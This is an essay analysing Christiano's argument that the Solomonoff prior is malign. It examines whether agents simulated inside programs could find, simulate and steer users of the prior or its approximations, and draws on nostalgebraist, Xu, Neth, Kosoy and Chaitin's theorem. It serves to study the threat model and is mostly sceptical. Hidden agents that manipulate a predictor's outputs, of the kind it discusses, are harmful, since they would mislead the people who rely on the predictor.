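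For a long record, the upper limit is useless. M(x) might be $2^{-1000}$, about $10^{-301}$, while the inputs on which the machine never prints anything might have a tenth of the total weight. The range would then run from about $10^{-301}$ to at least 0.1, however long the user waited.

M can learn any computable source because it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the source gives it. Hutter examined which kinds of prior can have this property for which kinds of source, 49 combinations in all, and found that no estimable prior has it for all computable sources, so none can replace M with the same guarantee. The rescaled version of M has the property but is only limit-computable, so stopping the calculation early does not give even a lower bound on the probability.

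### Drawing samples

An ordinary computer with a source of random bits can sample from M exactly. It runs the universal machine, flips a fair coin to supply each bit of input the machine reads, and records what the machine prints. By definition, the probability that the output begins with x is M(x).

A program can turn samples into a prediction by keeping only those that begin with the data x and counting how many of them continue with a 1. On average, it must draw 1/M(x) samples for each one it keeps. In the toy case where M(0101) was 10/8192, that is about 819 samples. If M(x) is $2^{-1000}$, it is about $10^{301}$. A computer that had checked a trillion samples per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{30}$.

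Realistic records require even more tries, because M(x) is roughly $2^{-k}$, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. For a record that compresses to ten thousand bytes, k is 80,000, and the user would need about $10^{24,000}$ tries to get one usable sample.

Silent programs are also a problem for sampling, even with unlimited samples. In the toy case with one 2-bit program still running and two 3-bit programs, half of all samples begin with x, so they are easy to collect. About a quarter of these continue with a 1 and a quarter with a 0. The other half come from the 2-bit program and have no next bit yet. More samples don't help, because each new sample from the 2-bit program lacks the same bit. If the user discards these samples, the prediction is 0.5, which is correct for the rescaled prior only if the 2-bit program never prints again.

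In a 2024 post, nostalgebraist denied that beings inside a program can use M in any strict sense. One commenter objected that these two procedures let a program use M in a fairly clear sense, since it can approximate M from below or use random bits to sample from it. Nostalgebraist answered that the estimates from below may be arbitrarily bad at any finite time and that the user cannot tell when they are, because M is not estimable. He suspected that sampling would meet a similar obstacle. The commenter mostly agreed, saying that one can draw samples from M but cannot use them to estimate conditional probabilities, but added that such approximations might still be good enough in practice.

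The commenter's comparison to Bayesian statistics is helpful but understates how hard M is to compute. In Bayesian statistics, calculating a posterior probability requires dividing by the total probability of the data, which is often too hard to calculate. Statisticians can avoid calculating the total by comparing how well two hypotheses fit the data. With M, a program fits the data if it prints x, and no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet printed x ever will.

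Each side was right about a different use of M. A program can generate random strings distributed according to M. But Christiano's argument is about users who condition M on a long record and act on the prediction, and neither procedure gives them that prediction with a known error.

Samples from M are more useful as training data. A network trained on them and scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each next symbol gets the best possible average score by matching M's conditional probabilities. The network can learn from every position in every sample, so no samples need to be discarded. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran randomly generated programs on universal machines and trained neural networks to predict the outputs. They concluded in *Learning Universal Predictors* that such data can teach networks general strategies for prediction.

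A network of this kind makes predictions quickly, unlike the other two procedures. But the score is an average over samples, and a record whose probability is $10^{-301}$ will never turn up in training. The network's predictions after such a record depend on how well it generalises from much more common strings. The training programs also need a time limit, so the slowest ones never contribute. The finished network is a computable predictor, so Putnam's procedure produces a computable sequence that the network fails to learn.

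### Leaving out long and slow programs

A user who wants a definite number by a definite time has to limit the search in advance. The simplest method, which always finishes, is to choose a maximum length n and a number of steps m, run every program of up to n bits for m steps, and ignore any later output. The total weight of the programs that have printed x stands in for M(x), and the total weight of those that have printed x1 stands in for M(x1). Dividing the second total by the first gives the predicted probability that the next bit is 1.

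Another commenter under nostalgebraist's post thought that people mean this approximation when they discuss the universal prior, and noted in support that programs of up to n bits cover more and more of the total weight as n grows. That is true, but someone with data x depends on the programs that print x, and their combined weight is only M(x). If M(x) is $10^{-301}$, a cut-off that misses just $10^{-100}$ of the total weight could still miss every program that fits the data.

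The length limit must therefore be at least the length of the shortest program that prints the record, and each extra bit doubles the number of programs to run. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits. Running each for a billion steps would take about 40 trillion years on a computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second. Truncation makes the prediction computable in principle, but nobody could compute it in practice for a record of any interest.

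The time budget distorts the approximation more than the length limit does, because it can exclude the shortest programs, which have the most weight. In the same toy case, if the budget runs out after the 2-bit program has printed x but before it prints the next bit, the rescaled prediction is 0.5, whatever bit the program would have printed with more time. Raising n and m together eventually corrects such errors, but it is not known when.

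A fixed budget of m steps also fails on long records. If the machine prints at most one bit per step, no program can print a record longer than m bits within the budget, so no programs are left to make predictions. The budget therefore has to grow with the data, for example as the square of the number of bits observed. Any computable rule for this growth gives a computable predictor.

A predictor with such limits can still have strong guarantees of its own. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 post, ends by observing that any machine meant to use Solomonoff's method would have to use an approximation, to which Christiano's argument may or may not apply. A commenter on the post proposed giving equal weight to all programs of exactly N bits and leaving out any that exceed a time limit T.

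Equal weights still favour simple programs. Suppose N is 100 and a predictor's program needs only 20 bits. The machine never reads the remaining 80 bits, so $2^{80}$ of the $2^{100}$ programs behave identically. Together they have a share of $2^{-20}$, the same as a 20-bit program has in M. By the same reasoning as for M, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the 20-bit predictor by at most 20 bits, however many predictions they make within the time limit. This guarantee resembles the one that makes M attractive, but it only compares the mixture with predictors that stay within both limits.

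A critic in the same discussion objected that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation. The remaining programs would be whatever the search had found to work, quite possibly another, more efficient learning algorithm, rather than theories of the world in the scientific sense. The defender accepted this and replied that most of science outside particle physics also consists of finding approximations that take less computation. The critic answered that when scientists compare theories, they judge the simplicity of the theory itself and do not count the approximations they use to work out its consequences.

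The guarantee supports the defender on accuracy. If some fast program predicts the data well, the mixture will soon do nearly as well, whether or not any program in it simulates the universe. But the guarantee limits only the total error over the whole record. It does not restrict how the successful programs arrive at their predictions or which predictions they get wrong. The critic was worried about both, because a program could have goals of its own and still make few errors.

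### Neth's dilemma

Truncating the universal prior requires choosing a time budget as well as a universal machine, and two users may differ in either choice. With the exact prior, the choice of machine matters less and less as data accumulate, so users' predictions converge. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this convergence does not carry over to computable approximations.

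The dilemma arises because, Neth argues, the usual answer to one complaint about the universal prior undermines the usual answer to another. The first complaint is that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders answer that people can use an approximation. The second is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. On a machine with unusual basic operations, "ten zeros and then ones forever" may have a shorter program than "zeros forever", so after ten zeros a user of that machine expects a 1. Defenders answer that enough data will bring the users of any two machines into agreement.

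The agreement between exact priors follows from how well each one learns. Solomonoff proved that if the data come from a computable source, the squared errors in M's predictions have a finite expected total over the infinite future. Hutter's version bounds this total at about 0.35 times the length in bits of the source's shortest description, plus a constant. Because the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero, so two users with different machines both end up with the true probabilities and therefore agree.

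Neth relies on a more general theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose p and q are probability measures over infinite sequences, and every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under q. Then, with probability one under p, the two come to agree on every question about the future, not just the next bit. Any two universal priors differ by at most a bounded factor, and Neth takes this to show that each satisfies the theorem's condition with respect to the other.

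A program has to use computable approximations in place of the exact priors. Neth requires these to be probability measures, since a user whose probabilities do not add up properly can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, namely one in which each symbol is less likely than the alternative, according to the measure, given the symbols before it. An approximation p therefore gives probability zero to some such sequence D, but another approximation q can give D a positive probability. If it does, the condition of the theorem fails. By a 2018 theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, q must then give a positive probability to the event that shared evidence drives p and q toward complete disagreement.

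Laplace's rule provides a simple example, although it is far cruder than any truncation of M. Let p be Laplace's rule, which never learns the sequence 101010..., and let q be an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and certainty that the data will be 101010... forever. Suppose that the data begin 1010101010. Laplace's rule gives these ten bits a probability of 1/2772, while the fixed pattern gives them a probability of one. The pattern's share of q therefore rises from one half to

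$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/2772} = \frac{2772}{2773} \approx 0.9996.$$

The probability that the next bit is 1 is now about 0.9998 under q and exactly 0.5 under p. If the pattern continues, these predictions never converge. The probability that it will continue forever approaches one under q but stays at zero under p.

The example also shows that p and q can assign different probabilities to permanent disagreement between them. Before any data arrive, p assigns it probability zero, because q contains p as one of its halves, while q assigns it probability one half.

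Neth considers the reply that one could allow only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. This would restore convergence, but users of these approximations would all have ruled out the same computable patterns before seeing any data, whereas the universal prior was attractive because it ruled out no computable patterns.

Another reply is that the approximations are only tools for reporting probabilities, and that the user's real prior is still M. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma if someone could have an uncomputable prior, but doubts that any physical agent can, because such an agent presumably acts according to something computable. Sterkenburg's point about stopping supports this doubt, because the user's behaviour depends only on the estimates and the rule for when to stop, whether or not M is called the real prior.

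The commenter who defended equal weights and a time limit claimed that predictors of this kind depend only loosely on the choice of universal machine, which partly answers Neth. One machine can imitate another using some extra bits and steps, so a program well within the limits on one machine will also fit within them on the other. Two users with different machines will both learn any pattern that such a program predicts. This agreement fails for programs close to the limits, which may fit on one machine but not the other.

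Neth's result shows that approximations of M are not guaranteed to converge, but it does not show that two sensible ones would disagree about ordinary data. If both contain a good model of the source, both learn it and their predictions converge. Nor is the result a problem for subjective Bayesians, who think that a prior expresses a person's own assumptions and never expected everyone's to converge. It does remove the main reason for treating all approximations of M as versions of the same thing. To work out what a particular user will predict, simulated agents would need to know the user's universal machine, length limit and time budget as well as the definition of M.

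## Whether simulated agents can search for and simulate users of the prior

In Christiano's argument, simulated agents search other worlds for people who rely on the universal prior, then work out what those people will observe. Both tasks require calculations about those people's worlds. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist sees a difficulty whether or not a Turing machine can run such a world.

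If the user has the exact prior, the user's world contains something like a halting oracle, so the agents cannot simulate that world. If the user's world is computable, the agents could simulate it given enough time, but the user must be relying on a computable approximation, because nothing in a computable world can compute M. Christiano argues that agents hold a large share of M, but an approximation may give their host program a much smaller share, or none. Nostalgebraist suspects that a practical approximation would, because people who need answers prefer fast programs, and a program that computes a whole world before printing anything useful is slow.

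So the agents can affect M but cannot calculate which effects they would like. They can calculate what they would like an approximation of M to predict, but nobody has shown that they can affect the approximation. Nostalgebraist found no presentation of the argument that deals with this mismatch.

One commenter under the same post agreed with the objection but preferred to call the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. The commenter thought the answer depends on how the user got access to an uncomputable prior or, failing that, on which approximation the user has. This seems the fairer judgment. The dilemma means that nobody can assess the danger without first describing the user, though it does not prove that every user is safe.

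### Affecting the prior without calculating it

For a user of the exact prior, the agents can know the direction of their influence without knowing its size. Let w be the combined weight of the host programs that the agents control and that have printed the user's data x. Let A be the weight of all other programs that print x and then a 1, and let B be the weight of everything else that prints x, including programs that then fall silent. M(x) is the sum of the three. The user's probability for a 1 is

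$$\frac{A + w}{A + B + w} \text{ if the agents print a 1, and } \frac{A}{A + B + w} \text{ if they print a 0.}$$

The difference is w/M(x), the agents' share of the prior. For example, if w, A and B are in the proportions 2, 3 and 5, the probability of a 1 is 0.5 when the agents print a 1 and 0.3 when they print a 0. Printing a 1 raises the user's probability of a 1 whatever A and B are, so the agents don't have to compute either to know whether they are raising or lowering it.

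The agents do need A and B to know whether the push will be enough. A user who acts only on probabilities above 0.6 would not act in this example. If the next observation were then a 0, the agents would have lost all their weight and gained nothing.

A commenter on nostalgebraist's post gives an example of how we could influence aliens in another world without searching for them or even knowing that they exist. Suppose that a very short program computes our universe, and that the universe has a centre close enough for a rocket to reach. We could leave a plaque there with the message that the answer to every question is SpongeBob. Aliens who ran our universe's program and looked at its centre would find the plaque, and some might then watch the cartoon.

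The plaque can influence only aliens who inspect our universe directly. Someone who conditions M on a record of observations doesn't examine what happens inside the programs. Conditioning removes a program that prints the plaque's text from the sum unless the record has the same text, so the agents have to find out what the record contains.

### Searching by running other worlds

In 2021 Christiano retold his argument as a story about a civilisation that tries to influence the prior. He wrote that, with enough computing power, its members could simulate the worlds they care about and keep only the important users of the prior, a method called rejection sampling. He thought that most likely this search would be computationally intractable and the civilisation would have to replace it with a scientific project lasting billions of years. Objections to literal simulation therefore do not refute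 his argument by themselves, because he expects the agents to rely largely on reasoning, but they do show how much that reasoning would have to achieve.

Agents who search by running a world's program can confirm that it contains a user once one appears. If none has appeared, they have no general method for telling whether one ever will, for the same reason that nobody can always tell whether a program will print anything more. They can list the users they find but cannot know when the list is complete. An incomplete list is enough for choosing a target, but not for weighing that target against all the others, which Christiano's agents would do if they could.

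The search is also slow. To avoid waiting forever on a world that never produces a user, the agents must run many programs side by side. One standard schedule gives each program of k bits a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the computing time. If the program for the user's world is 100 bits long, it advances by one step for every $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) steps of the search. Agents who already know which worlds are worth simulating can skip most of this work, but identifying those worlds is the important part of the search, and they must have done it some other way.

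In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers the objection that the agents have other uses for their computers and may decide that distant users are not worth the effort. Xu replies that the effort is roughly fixed while the influence may extend to many worlds, and that agents with a great deal of computing power may find it easy to study worlds simpler than their own.

He concedes that the computation required would rise if other worlds' use of the prior depended heavily on precise historical details. It always does when a user conditions on a long record, because the record consists of such details. If the record came from a camera, a simulation could get every war and scientific discovery right and still fail to match the record because a bird flew past a second too late.

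### A simulation that contains the simulators

Another problem arises if the user runs the agents' own host program, as some users must for the agents to have any influence through an approximation that works by running programs. A full simulation of such a user includes the user's computer, which is running the host program, which contains the agents, who are simulating the user. Nostalgebraist observes that each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, because every layer contains much besides the next one.

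Suppose the agents' computers account for a tenth of the host program's steps, the user's calculation accounts for a tenth of the steps in the world those computers simulate, and a copy of the host program accounts for a tenth of that calculation. The inner copy then advances one step for every thousand steps of the outer one. These fractions are very generous, since most of any world consists of things other than computers.

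Write s for this slowdown and $t_0$ for the step at which life has appeared and the agents begin their simulation. When the host program has reached step t, the inner copy has reached at most

$$\frac{t - t_0}{s}.$$

It may have reached much less, since the simulated world also needs time to produce a user. Setting that delay aside, and taking $t_0$ as a trillion steps and s as 1,000, the layers advance like this:

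| Step of the host program | Step of the copy inside it | Step of the copy inside that copy |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{12}$ | 0 | not yet started |
| $2 \times 10^{12}$ | $10^{9}$ | not yet started |
| $1.001 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{12}$ | 0 |
| $1.001001 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.001 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{12}$ |

The copy falls further behind with every step. Suppose that the output channel reads a bit at step $2 \times 10^{12}$. The agents will not see their inner copy reach that moment until step $2.001 \times 10^{15}$, a step number about a thousand times larger. By then they can no longer change the bit, because the event they hoped to control is, in nostalgebraist's terms, in their own distant past.

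This rules out a plan in which the agents watch themselves influence the user and then decide whether to go through with it. Nostalgebraist concedes that they might use inference to get ahead of the slow simulation. For example, they could guess that the user will reread a channel they have read once. Deciding which bit to print would be harder, because the agents would have to forecast events in the user's world over an extremely long period.

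The agents could also simulate Earth first, store their predictions, and broadcast them later at whatever speed the channel requires. Xu proposes this for channels that read a cell at every tick of the agents' world, which is too fast for anyone to simulate Earth between bits. Xu admits that physics may not let anyone control a cell at every tick, in which case the agents would choose the simplest channel they can control.

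Waiting requires an output channel that starts late, and the host program has to specify the starting time. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Abram Demski noticed that a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. That is true of most late times, but the agents can choose one with a short description. If their simulation finishes at step $3.7 \times 10^{41}$, they can stay idle until step $10^{42}$. The delay makes almost no difference to a user of the exact prior, who ignores running time, but a user of an approximation has to run the host program until the broadcast begins.

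### What the time budget excludes

This lets us state nostalgebraist's objection more precisely, as a limit on what the agents can simulate. The derivation does not come from the post or its comments.

Suppose a user wants to predict the bit that follows data x, and runs every program of up to n bits for at most m steps each. A host program has printed x, and the user counts its next bit only if it appears by step m. Suppose also that the agents want to learn the user's answer before they choose that bit, and do so by simulating the user's whole calculation one step at a time.

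1. The calculation runs at least one program for the full m steps. Some very short programs loop forever, so this is true of any budget once n is large enough to include one of them.
2. The host program spends at least one of its own steps on each step that the agents simulate.
3. The agents did not start until step $t_0$, so they finish after step $t_0 + m$.
4. They choose their bit only after they finish, so the host program prints it after step m, and the user does not count it.

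The agents can therefore simulate the user's whole calculation or contribute to its result, but not both. A larger budget doesn't help them. Suppose m is $10^{15}$ and a million programs are still running when the budget expires. The simulation then takes at least $10^{21}$ steps. If the user raises m to $10^{21}$ to accommodate the agents, the calculation they have to simulate grows to at least $10^{27}$ steps.

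The agents could avoid the nesting problem by putting a placeholder in the user's calculation instead of simulating their own host program. They would then work out the user's answer twice, once with a 1 in the placeholder and once with a 0. This removes the regress, because they know that they will print one or the other. But they still have to simulate the other programs, and a single one that runs for the full m steps is enough to make them late.

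The derivation assumes that the agents have no shortcuts. If they could recognise that a program is looping, or prove what it will print, they could skip most of its steps. How much they could learn through such reasoning is a separate question from what they could learn by simulation.

The second step also leaves out constant-factor speed-ups. A machine that packs several symbols into each cell of its tape can sometimes do the work of several steps in one, but any given host program gains only a fixed factor this way. If the factor is 1,000 and a million programs run to the limit, the agents are still about a thousand times too slow.

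Parallel computing inside the agents' world doesn't let them do more computation than the host program's budget allows. In a cellular automaton every cell changes at each tick, so the agents could have a million computers working at the same time. But the host program has to update those cells one after another, and every update uses up part of its budget.

### The question and the answer

To influence a prediction, the agents need to know the record on which the user conditions, but they do not strictly need the probability that the prior or the approximation returns. The time-budget result and the impossibility of computing M apply only to agents who calculate that probability. Agents might therefore simulate the user's history up to the moment the user first consults the prior, and stop there.

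This is possible even for some users of the exact prior. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, one reader imagines a normal computable world in which an app appears on someone's phone. The user enters a string of bits, and the app instantly returns the next bit according to the string's shortest description, which no program can do in general. The world follows its ordinary rules except when the app appears and whenever someone uses it. A program can therefore compute this world up to the first use of the app, just as code with a missing function can run until the line that calls it.

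An app that returned probabilities from M would leave the agents in the same position, because they never need a value of M. When their simulation reaches the first use, they have the complete record and can begin to print it. They can also test made-up answers. For example, they might tell one copy of the simulated user that the probability of a 1 is 0.9, tell another that it is 0.1, and watch what each copy does. That would show them which answer they prefer, and they already know that printing a 1 raises the probability.

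Nostalgebraist is therefore right that a Turing machine cannot simulate the whole history of anyone who uses the exact prior, but this does not rule out simulating the part before the first use. Such users may still be rare or nonexistent. The reader who invented the app calls it the premise of a web novel, and suspects that some simpler worlds also contain such devices, but gives no example.

After the first consultation, the user's history depends on the answer. The user may buy a house or cancel a journey because of it, and the camera may record the consequences. Agents who want to target a second consultation must print this part of the record too, but they can no longer obtain it by simulating the world under its ordinary rules.

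If the user only acts on whether the probability is above or below one half, each consultation leads to one of two histories, and the agents could guess which one by picking at random. They have an even chance of being right, so they lose one bit of weight with each guess. A host program can include randomness in its physics by reading further coin flips from its input, and the runs in which every guess is correct stay in the sum. After 40 consultations the agents have lost 40 bits, which is as much as they gain from choosing their targets carefully, even at the upper end of Xu's estimates.

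The agents' rivals face the same limitation. A program that computes the user's world directly cannot reproduce the app either, so it also needs one additional bit for each answer whose effects appear in the record. The user's reliance on an uncomputable device therefore limits how well any program can predict the later record, but it does not put the agents at a disadvantage relative to their rivals.

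### Users who run programs for long enough

If the user consults an approximation of the prior, the agents must learn even what the user is asking within the time budget. Suppose that computing the history of the user's world up to the consultation takes $u$ steps. Agents who obtain the record by running that history finish after step $t_0 + u$. They can therefore finish in time only if the user runs the host program for more steps than it takes to compute that history.

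The user's computers are part of that world and account for only some of the steps needed to compute it. If they account for a millionth of those steps, the world goes through a million times u steps while they run one program for u steps. At a constant rate, the user would wait a million times the current age of the world for the answer. The agents could reduce u by simulating only the room that contains the camera, but they would then have to know how the room was arranged at the start, which is the kind of fact they hoped to learn from the simulation.

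A comment under *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* reaches a similar limit from the user's side. The commenter calls a program poisoned if intelligent beings inside it determine its output by leaving messages in many places where a reader might look. The commenter argues that poisoned programs contribute exactly nothing to any approximation we could run, because nobody has enough computing power to run them to the end. They would contribute in a world with far more computing power, so the commenter concludes that a good enough approximation would show the effects of manipulation. This conclusion is sound if such programs print the user's record. But if the agents rely on literal simulation, an approximation is good enough only when the user's computers can do more work than the user's whole world has done so far.

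The same limits apply to Wei Dai's version of the attack, which *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes at length. In this version, the agents build physical reconstructions of the user's world, a trillion at a time, instead of writing out their predictions bit by bit. They hide tiny robots in the reconstructions that can interfere at crucial moments. The host program outputs whatever the reconstructed user observes. Once an interference has had its effect, the agents shut that reconstruction down and start a new one. They are supposed to start it from the user's real history, but they have no access to that, so in practice they use a copy in which they have not interfered.

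The post therefore requires the user's world to be computable, and preferably simple. The undisturbed copy can then continue past the user's first consultation, because the reconstructed user performs the same approximate calculation as the real one. But this calculation takes the host program more than m steps, so anything the reconstruction prints afterwards comes too late for a user who can still run only m steps.

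If the budget grows between consultations, the later output could fit within it. But if a million programs run to the limit at the first consultation, the second budget must be more than a million times the first. If the user sets the budget equal to the square of the number of bits observed, the record would have to become more than a thousand times longer before the agents could use literal simulation to influence a second decision. A camera that had run for a year before the first consultation would have to run for more than a thousand years before the second.

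All of these limits depend on the assumption that the user approximates the prior by running programs. In another reply to nostalgebraist, a commenter suggests that the user might instead reach conclusions about the prior by ordinary reasoning, which takes far fewer steps than running a world. The agents could then simulate that reasoning without simulating themselves, and the commenter adds that they have more control the more accurate the reasoning is. Christiano's 2021 account similarly describes a user who thinks about the exact prior and never runs the host program. In that case the agents have enough computation to simulate the user, but what they print matters only if the user can infer it correctly. The user must then predict a very long calculation without carrying it out, which is the same difficulty the agents had.

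## Whether agents can predict the prior without computing it

Simulated agents can neither compute the universal prior nor simulate everyone who uses it, but they might still learn enough about it through reasoning to steer it. Astronomers similarly predict eclipses centuries ahead without following every particle in the solar system. Nostalgebraist raises this possibility near the end of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, where he asks whether there is a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to steer it. He thinks the argument that the prior is malign depends on this gap, and that nobody who has presented the argument has shown it exists.

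### Steering a search

His doubt comes from a general argument about searches. One can think of the prior as a search through all programs for those that fit the data, and the agents live inside one of those programs. To steer the search, they would have to know how the other programs will perform. But if they knew that, the user could discard the other programs and ask the agents what the search would have found. Nostalgebraist admits that this argument is too strong as stated, since partial knowledge might be enough to steer the search but not to replace it.

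One commenter replied that such gaps are common. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of them can gain influence by guessing which signs of competence the government will look for and where the other nine are weak, without building a second government staffed with copies of the other experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same, so each expert has to reason about all the rest, and only one who is much better than the others can count on success. The first commenter answered that one such expert is enough to prove the point, and that even among equals, the best player tends to win a game in which everyone moves at once.

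The example shows that influencing a decision can take less knowledge than making it, but the expert succeeds by impressing a judge who relies on appearances. A host program gains weight in M only by being short and printing the right bits, so knowing what impresses people doesn't help the agents. They need to know the user's record and, to judge their influence, the weight of the other programs that fit that record.

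A third commenter described a puzzle where several people try to find the volume of a pyramid. Each has different measurements and knows what kind of measurements the others have. One person knows every angle of the triangular faces and the radius of the sphere that passes through all the corners. Another knows only the areas of the faces. If the base is also a triangle, the angles fix the pyramid's shape and the radius fixes its size, so the first person can calculate the volume exactly. The second person can't, because pyramids with the same face areas can have different shapes. If all four faces have an area of 1, for example, the volume can be anything up to about 0.41. Anyone good at geometry can work out what each person can conclude without simulating their thoughts.

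The commenter suggested that agents could treat other worlds in the same way. They would work out which kinds of world are common, what beings live there and how those beings reason, and then skip to the outcome in which everyone makes their best move. The commenter called this speculative and knew of no proof that it works. The puzzle assumes that all the players are perfectly skilled, because otherwise solving it would require predicting their mistakes. Skill makes players predictable, but most programs in M contain no players, and in general the only way to find out what such a program prints is to run it.

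### Metacosmology

In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, calls the statistical study of other worlds "metacosmology". It would describe which worlds with simple laws produce intelligent life, and what kinds of minds and civilisations arise there. Nobody could use it to follow a single world in detail, but it might be possible to estimate some averages. Similarly, a demographer can estimate how many people in a country will die next year without knowing which ones.

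Kosoy introduces the idea with a story in which the predictor does the reasoning instead of the agents. A highly intelligent being wakes without memories in a chalk circle, and seven wizards ask it to save their world. It soon understands the local laws of nature, but they do not explain why it is itself rather than one of the wizards or a village milkmaid. It finds an explanation in metacosmology. Many simple worlds contain civilisations that would simulate this scene from the being's point of view to make it conclude that it is in a simulation. The being decides that these civilisations are its true creators and sets out to please them, although it has never simulated one.

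Kosoy concludes that the argument does not depend on the details of the universal prior. In her view, a reasoner is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, judges theories by how well they predict its own observations, and is clever enough to work out metacosmology. Such a reasoner needs a theory of physics and a rule for locating its observations in the world. She believes the simulation hypothesis can supply this rule in fewer bits.

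Christiano objected that a predictor that finds and runs a program much smarter than itself is making terrible use of its computing power. Kosoy replied that the predictor infers what the attackers would do by reasoning about them, without running them, and that this need not be wasteful. Christiano agreed that this was better, but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world if one could learn the same things directly. Kosoy then asked him to imagine that metacosmology explained the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, as the value that simulators prefer. She suggested that it would then be rational to reason about the simulators.

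Nobody has made such a discovery, and metacosmology has no results yet. Another reviewer of Xu's post says the central questions are how many worlds with agents exist among programs below a given length, and how many users of the prior exist among programs below some other length. The reviewer complains that neither the argument nor the objections Xu considers address these questions.

With such a theory, the agents might be able to predict which universal machines people tend to adopt and what they use the prior to decide, but not what a particular camera recorded. If their knowledge left one bit per second of the recording uncertain, they would have to guess more than 31 million bits to print a year of it, and each guess would halve the weight of their host program. Xu estimates that they gain only 30 to 40 bits by choosing their targets carefully. A rival program that computes the user's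 world exactly has to specify only the bits that are truly random. The agents can therefore use statistics to decide where to look, but they still need the exact history of any user who conditions on a long record.

Christiano has conceded something close to this. He told an early critic that the hardest part for the agents, harder than the search, is handling cases where an exact simulation of history takes a great deal of computation and predicts much better than anything that takes less. He wrote that in such cases the actual prior might be harmless once conditioned on real data. He did not think this would protect someone who only reasons about the prior, because that person is no better than the agents at telling whether a simulated history is exactly right.

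*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that agents in different worlds may need to coordinate, which may be difficult because their worlds are computable and so give them no access to M.

Reasoning would also reduce the computing power needed, which Xu considers, since the agents would have less to simulate. Christiano adds that the effort doesn't have to be worthwhile in every world. If it took too many resources in nine worlds out of ten, the agents could still act from the remaining tenth, a loss of only about three bits.

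Users could also deliberately make their prior harder to predict. Xu suggests that they choose their universal machine based on precise historical details, so that agents would have to simulate this history to find out which prior the users will consult. Agents who could not simulate it would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by concentrating on users whose machine favours their world. But Xu cautions that simulating history precisely may not be difficult in some worlds.

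### What the agents can prove about their rivals

It is possible to prove some things about M without computing it. Suppose that a program of ten bits prints 0s forever. M then gives every row of 0s a probability of at least $2^{-10}$, however long the row is. Write $0^n$ for a row of n zeros. The sequences 1, 01, 001 and so on exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most one. The probability of a 1 after n zeros is $M(0^n1)/M(0^n)$, and therefore

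$$\sum_{n} \frac{M(0^n1)}{M(0^n)} \le 2^{10} \sum_{n} M(0^n1) \le 1024.$$

Over the first million predictions, the average probability of a 1 is at most about 0.001.

But this average reveals little about any particular moment. "A million 0s and then a 1" has a shorter description than "873,264 0s and then a 1", so M very likely gives a higher probability to a break after exactly a million 0s than after exactly 873,264. One would have to know the lengths of the shortest programs for these sequences to calculate how much higher.

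The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. To show that K(x) is at most 500, it is enough to produce a 500-bit program that prints x and stops. To show that K(x) is more than 500, one has to rule out every program of up to 500 bits, including those that are still running. Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s that such proofs have a limit. For any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough to check calculations and whose consequences a program can list, there is a number c such that no proof from the axioms shows that K(x) is greater than c for any string x.

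Suppose a 10,000-bit program goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity of more than 11,000, and then prints that string. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that supposedly has no program of 11,000 bits or fewer. That is a contradiction, so the program never finds such a proof, and none exists. The axioms therefore cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity of more than 11,000, even though nearly all 12,000-bit strings do. There are so few programs of 11,000 bits or fewer that they can print fewer than one in $2^{999}$ of those strings.

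Agents can add new axioms, but each one raises the limit by little more than the number of bits needed to write it down. They also have no general method for checking that a new axiom is true.

Chaitin's theorem makes it hard for the agents to judge their share of the prior. Suppose their way of printing the user's record takes 20,000 bits, including everything needed to select this user, and the shortest known rival takes 20,003 bits. Among the programs they know of, the agents hold eight ninths of the weight. A single undiscovered rival of 19,997 bits would reduce their share to about 11 per cent, and one of 19,990 bits to about 0.1 per cent. They might find such a rival by searching, but if c is 11,000 they cannot prove that there is none. Chaitin's argument applies here because the proof-searching program it uses contains no agents, so that program would itself be a short rival.

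The agents could rely on experience instead. If they have searched hard for a shorter rival and found none, they may reasonably think that one is unlikely to exist. But this evidence can mislead them. The digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, so someone who had never heard of π might well think that a million of them could not be compressed, although a short program prints them all. Estimates based on known programs also tend to underestimate the rivals, because a search can miss rivals but cannot find ones that do not exist.

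Agents do not need a proof to act, because a cheap attempt may be worth making even if it will probably fail.

The same limit applies to people who argue about the agents. They can show that a type of program can be short by writing a short one, but they cannot prove that every program of that type is longer than c bits. They can still compare two types by showing how to convert any program of one type into a shorter program of the other. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof only if the conversion saves more than c bits.

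### Which rule reads the agents' world

The agents never see their host program's output, so they cannot test their theories about its output channel. The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argued in 2021 that they would fail for this reason. In his version, the agents' world is on the work tapes of a Turing machine, and separate instructions control the output tape. His example has two work tapes and an input tape, each showing a 0 or a 1, and ten internal states. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 80 situations, and in each one the machine writes a 0, writes a 1 or writes nothing. That allows $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $1.5 \times 10^{38}$. Even if the agents knew everything else about the machine, they would have to guess which rule it uses, which is equivalent to guessing about 127 bits correctly.

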